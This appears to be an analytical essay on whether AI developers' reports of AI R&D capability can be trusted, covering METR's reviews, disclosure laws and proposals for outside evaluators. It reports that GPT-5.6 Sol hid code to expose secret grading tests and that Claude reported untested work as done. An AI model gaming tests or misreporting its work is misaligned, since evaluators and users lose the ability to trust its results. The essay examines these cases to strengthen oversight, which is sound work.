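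Accuracy is also harder to define for reports on AI R&D ability. Lenders' forecasts can be checked against actual defaults, and reported exhaust emissions against laboratory measurements of nitrogen oxides, but no later event settles whether an AI model was as helpful as a mid-career research engineer. A developer could compare its forecasts with the later pace of its research, much as supervisors compare banks' trading losses with their value-at-risk estimates, but it would still have to work out how much of any speed-up came from the model. Without an agreed measure, a company can be biased for years and still defend each judgement.

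A bank gains nothing from overstating the risk of its loans to its supervisor, but an AI developer may benefit commercially from appearing close to its threshold. We would expect scores to be too low based on the bank studies and too high based on the leaderboards. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the audience and on how near the model is to the threshold, so neither comparison gives readers a general correction for published AI R&D scores.

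## Outside checks and legal duties

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen and corrected Llama 4's ranking by taking a second measurement. For claims about AI R&D ability, METR, the evaluation organisation behind RE-Bench, usually provides the second measurement. In 2026, METR examined claims by Anthropic and OpenAI. It mostly agreed with their conclusions, but it found some of the evidence too weak to support them and could not always produce better evidence itself.

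### The staff survey behind Anthropic's ruling

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument covered research in every field, and Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator because it understands that field best. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR (2026) announced the results of its review of this argument on 8 May.

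METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, in which staff had to estimate whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent. Even if everyone had chosen it, that would have been weak support for calling the risk very low.

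Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer from the rest, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. It later wrote that these people had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR called this a significant issue in its original review but left it out of a second version, which it wrote assuming Anthropic would correct the report.

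METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure was biased even without pressure. If four people had misread the question, and two had answered too high and two too low, the follow-up would have corrected only the high answers.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff learned from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Karnofsky had felt pressure on similar judgements about the higher threshold. METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

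METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI progress could speed up dramatically without it. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, the danger that Anthropic was worried about might arise even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a whole field of research. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's decision was therefore right, but much of the evidence for it came after the model's release. That is a poor way to rule out a dangerous capability, because a wrong decision would also have been discovered after release.

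Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. METR, which had the right to disclose any redactions, says there were none. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made the veto less useful, since readers would have suspected bad news if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

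The review took about two months from its official start on 6 March to publication. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### What replaced the survey

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". Anthropic's later decisions relied more on other evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, draws on 886 everyday uses by staff. Claude presented an unverified guess as fact in 41 of them and reported unfinished or untested work as done in 16. In one case, it told a colleague it had tested a revenue report from end to end, but the report failed as soon as the colleague ran it.

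These examples are more informative than a box marked "<50%", but they can't settle the question either, because human researchers also make careless mistakes and the card has no comparable count for them. Anthropic also cites its index of general capability, which rose in line with the recent trend, and internal measures of research speed, which it keeps mostly private for competitive reasons.

Outsiders had less to examine by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model's weaknesses only in general terms, and the company no longer ran the old automated tests. It reported results from CoBench, a newer test in which a model must find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Anthropic expects any model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Stating the threshold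 is an improvement on OpenAI's debugging test, but nobody outside Anthropic can run CoBench because it uses the company's internal code, logs and messages.

For the same reason, outsiders cannot find some errors by reading the cards that developers publish. In June, Anthropic disclosed that it had run its language-model training test on different types of processor, which distorted the results. On fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42.42 times to 60.81. Anthropic's essay on self-improvement had given about 52 times for what seems to be the same test. The company also admitted that it had printed the wrong score for another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These errors did not affect any verdict, since the models were far above the test's threshold of 4 times. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the errors.

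### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR summarises an AI model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different estimates from the same data.

| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
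|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use for grading. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

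The counting rule has a large effect on the time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take an expert 20 hours, and it solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30 per cent, so the time horizon is probably below 20 hours. Counting them as successes gives 80 per cent, which puts the horizon well above 20 hours. Leaving them out gives 60 per cent, but only five tasks remain, which is why METR's middle estimate is so uncertain.

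None of the three rules is right for every purpose. A customer who wants working software gets nothing from a model that finds the answer key, and so should prefer the lowest figure. For a rule-out evaluation, that figure could be falsely reassuring, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting a cheat as a success risks overstating the model's ability, because exploiting a faulty test takes different skills from doing the work.

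A single time horizon for Sol therefore means little unless readers know how cheating was counted. A developer could truthfully publish the highest figure, 270 hours, in its launch material and the lowest, 11 hours, in its system card. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Any numerical limit that replaced a vague threshold would have to specify how to count cheating. Critics of OpenAI's Critical threshold have suggested a halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has passed two months, or about 330 hours of full-time work. Sol would have been at about 3 per cent of that limit under METR's standard rule and at more than 80 per cent if cheating counted as success. The developer's training would also affect how often the model cheats.

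METR concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In July, OpenAI was deciding whether Sol had reached High, a much lower level, and METR's published summary does not address that question.

OpenAI's terms resembled Anthropic's. Its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though OpenAI and METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

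### Access and independence

METR's work on Sol partly filled the gap that critics had found in the GPT-5.5 system card, which named no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

Naming an evaluator does not guarantee a full test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. This case concerned safeguards, but evaluators of AI R&D ability have the same difficulty when a developer controls which version they get and for how long.

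For Mythos 5, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability without harder tasks, more time and more information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and Anthropic called this consistent with its own conclusion. The two are consistent, but METR's judgment leaves unchecked whether the model had doubled the pace of AI progress, which would not require full automation.

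METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. Its conclusions depended mainly on background evidence and on what Anthropic provided, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

The Mythos 5.1 assessment includes one of the few outside comments on targeted training by a large developer. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a version of the NanoGPT speed-training task, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the models' training for similar tasks. The model was below expert level on two tests that required more judgement, one of them an open-ended research project.

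Targeted training would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary progress if models learn faster from tasks with clear scores. METR could have used a list of the training tasks to choose between these explanations, or tested them by changing the speed-training task without changing its difficulty. Its suspicion is still useful because it suggests that one of Anthropic's models may have been trained to score higher on an AI R&D test rather than lower.

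METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it would fail the independence standards for accountants, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

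The point about authority is hard to answer. The charge of dependence is less convincing as a description of METR's conduct so far, because METR has published a review in which it called Anthropic's main evidence inadequate. However, readers see only the reviews that companies agreed to and did not block. A company that expected a damaging result could decline the review, and nobody would know what the review would have found.

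Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request outside review of the company's risk reports, but according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August 2026 report. He thought it should at least do so next time. In the August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests were saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. An outside reviewer would have been most useful for checking the many indicators that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

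### Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development

Outsiders who lack a special arrangement must test the version of a model that customers get. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had deliberately made the customer version worse at some AI development work, such as building systems for training large language models and designing AI chips.

At first, Anthropic described the limits in the system card but did not tell users when they were being applied. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* drew attention to the passage. The model openly handed users over to a weaker one for biology and cybersecurity, but for AI development it would keep answering, less effectively. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights.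 The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Researchers objected to the policy within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The company apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible.

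Anthropic updated the card on 11 June. The limits remained, but testers could now see when they applied. A flagged request in the Claude apps now goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. When a flagged request comes through the programming interface, Anthropic blocks it and gives a reason, unless the developer has chosen the automatic switch.

Fable 5's safeguards could lower its scores on independent benchmarks. On Anthropic's training speed test, Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of 69.61 times and Opus 4.8 achieved 32.64 times. If the safeguards sent the whole of a similar task to Opus 4.8, an outsider testing Fable 5 would record less than half of the underlying model's result. The outsider might have concluded from the hidden version of the safeguards that Anthropic had exaggerated, but the visible version lets testers report the affected runs separately. Most Kaggle-style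 tasks would probably not trigger the safeguards, which Anthropic says target only the largest-scale AI development.

The hidden limits would have looked like developer sandbagging to an outside tester, but they did not weaken the evidence behind Anthropic's own ruling, because both Anthropic and METR based their AI R&D assessments on Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic says it introduced the limits to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The limits also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the policy alone does not show which motive mattered more. Either way, Anthropic gave up a small amount of business to limit sales of a skill its competitors might want to buy.

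### Legal duties in California, New York and the EU

Until recently, a developer that misreported a capability mainly risked its reputation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

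| Rule | Publishing results | Quality of testing | False statements | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time of release | No standard for elicitation | Prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar to California | No standard for elicitation | Similar to California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
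| EU Code, with the AI Act | A full report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where needed | State-of-the-art elicitation | The AI Act penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to regulators | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. A developer can still move a threshold, but if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic explained its February rewrite publicly, so the rule would matter more for a company that preferred not to explain its changes.

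The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading human control. The definition does not mention faster AI research, but the law may cover AI R&D claims indirectly. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as its way of meeting the Californian and European rules, and that framework includes the automated AI R&D threshold. A knowingly false claim that a model was below the threshold would therefore probably count as a false statement about compliance.

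SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which can include honest but generous judgements. Anthropic could probably defend its February ruling on that basis, since METR agreed with the conclusion. The law therefore does more to discourage developers from inventing results than from arguing inconvenient ones away. Its whistleblower protections could help expose invented results, since some staff would usually know about them.

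The American fines are too small to change developers' incentives much. If one unit in the simple model is $1 million, crossing the threshold costs a developer $40 million, and the developer benefits from hiding a capability up to 20 points above it. A $1 million fine with a one-in-four chance of discovery adds an expected penalty of $0.25 million, which reduces the 20 points to (40 − 0.25)/2, or about 19.9. New York's higher fine for repeated violations would reduce it to about 19.6. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the loss of government customers could cost far more, but developers already faced those risks before these laws.

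The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a hypothetical company with €20 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is €600 million. At the same 25 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be €150 million, well over the €40 million that the company could save by hiding a crossing. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but in this example even a third of it would make the expected penalty larger than the saving.

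The Code also requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to reduce the risk that a test understates a model's ability or that the model deceives its testers. They must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. They must generally use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A developer that tested an AI agent with a poor scaffold and a two-hour limit would find the elicitation standard hard to meet. But "state-of-the-art" is open to argument, and in the experiments with different scaffolds, no single scaffold was best for every model.

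The European approach also allows the kind of confidential reporting that Bond and Zeng's model favours, though the public then has to trust the AI Office to read the reports carefully.

These rules mostly weaken the pressure to score low and do much less about inflated scores. None requires a developer to disclose how many benchmark-like tasks it used in training, and a misleading chart of ML engineering results is not a statement about catastrophic risk. General laws on advertising and investor protection could apply to such a chart. Investor protection law has become more relevant since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, because investors who bought shares relying on a misleading claim could sue.

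### Proposals to let outsiders decide

Transformer argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should decide whether its own models are safe to release. Critics of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold want independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed it. Either change would keep the developer's interests out of the final decision. METR's review shows how differently an outsider can interpret the same evidence.

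But if the developer still ran the tests, using an independent judge could make the scores less accurate. In the simple model, a developer could do better by arguing away an accurate score than by hiding the capability with weak tests. An independent judge would make that argument less likely to succeed, so weak tests could become the developer's better option. Independent decisions therefore need independent testing, or at least a reliable way to check the developer's elicitation.

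Independent evaluation would require much better access than METR has had. Evaluators would need versions of the model without extra safeguards, enough time and computing power to try several scaffolds, and information about the training tasks. For thresholds that depend on the pace of AI progress, they would also need the internal measures that Anthropic redacts. Even then, somebody would have to decide what counts as a mid-career engineer or a doubled rate of progress. An independent body could misjudge this, but it would have less incentive to err in the developer's favour.

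A more modest option is to audit whether companies follow their own policies. Transformer reported in April 2026 on an Illinois bill that would add such audits to the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An auditor could catch OpenAI if it broke its promise to use the best available scaffolds, but could do little about a company that had promised less. Strict audits would also give companies another reason to make their promises vague.

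Anthropic has proposed a third arrangement. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company would give outside evaluators lasting access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would have access like that of employees, so they could examine training as well as finished models and check whether the company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

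Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison only partly supports embedding them. With permanent access, evaluators could see a strong internal test result that never reached a system card, or the discussion in which staff explained away a result. But Behn and colleagues found that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant, which suggests that people who work alongside a company may become easier to persuade. Bank supervisors also have legal powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have access because Anthropic allows it. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators throughout the industry.

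### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the development of the most capable models. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

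Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It covers research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models and applies to each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Häggström finds the offer almost absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time.

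A wait restricts a developer's own research rather than its sales, so it affects the developer's incentive to build AI R&D skill for internal use. In the simple model, each point of capability was worth 3 to the developer's research. If a new model is 20 points better than the last one and would be in use for 180 days, the improvement is worth 60. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so the developer loses only part of that value.

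| Wait | Research value lost | Cost of crossing, if a high finding triggers the wait | Hiding range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 20 points |
| 14 days | about 5 | about 45 | about 22 points |
| 60 days | 20 | 60 | 30 points |
| 90 days | 30 | 70 | 35 points |

A 90-day wait would widen the hiding range by three quarters, because a high finding would do the company more harm. These figures may understate the harm when competition is close. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The legal wait would be up to twice as long. But a law would make American rivals wait too, so each company would lose less ground than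 if it waited alone. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's voluntary measures. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, although one day's price can move for many reasons.

The wait would also help measurement. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, while a 60-day wait would give evaluators more than 40. They could use the extra time to try better scaffolds, write new tasks and investigate suspected cheating before the model began to influence its successor. Better testing would make discovery more likely, which would offset some of the extra incentive to hide.

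If developers decide for themselves whether a model is much stronger or advances the frontier, and so triggers the wait, they will have a reason to describe it modestly. Anthropic's September card describes Mythos 5.1 as advancing the frontier and also as comparable to earlier models in AI R&D. The model scored 161.98 on the company's capability index, against 160.73 for Opus 5, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. With evidence like this, a developer could defend either waiting or not waiting.

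Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by tying the wait to something harder to reinterpret than a benchmark score, such as the computing power used in training. A developer could then report a high AI R&D score without lengthening its wait. The rule would delay some harmless models and miss improvements that need little computing power, so it would have to supplement capability tests.

None of this is law yet. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled. However, Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January. Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. A federal law that replaced state rules could remove the California and New York requirements to publish results, even if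 it added a waiting period.
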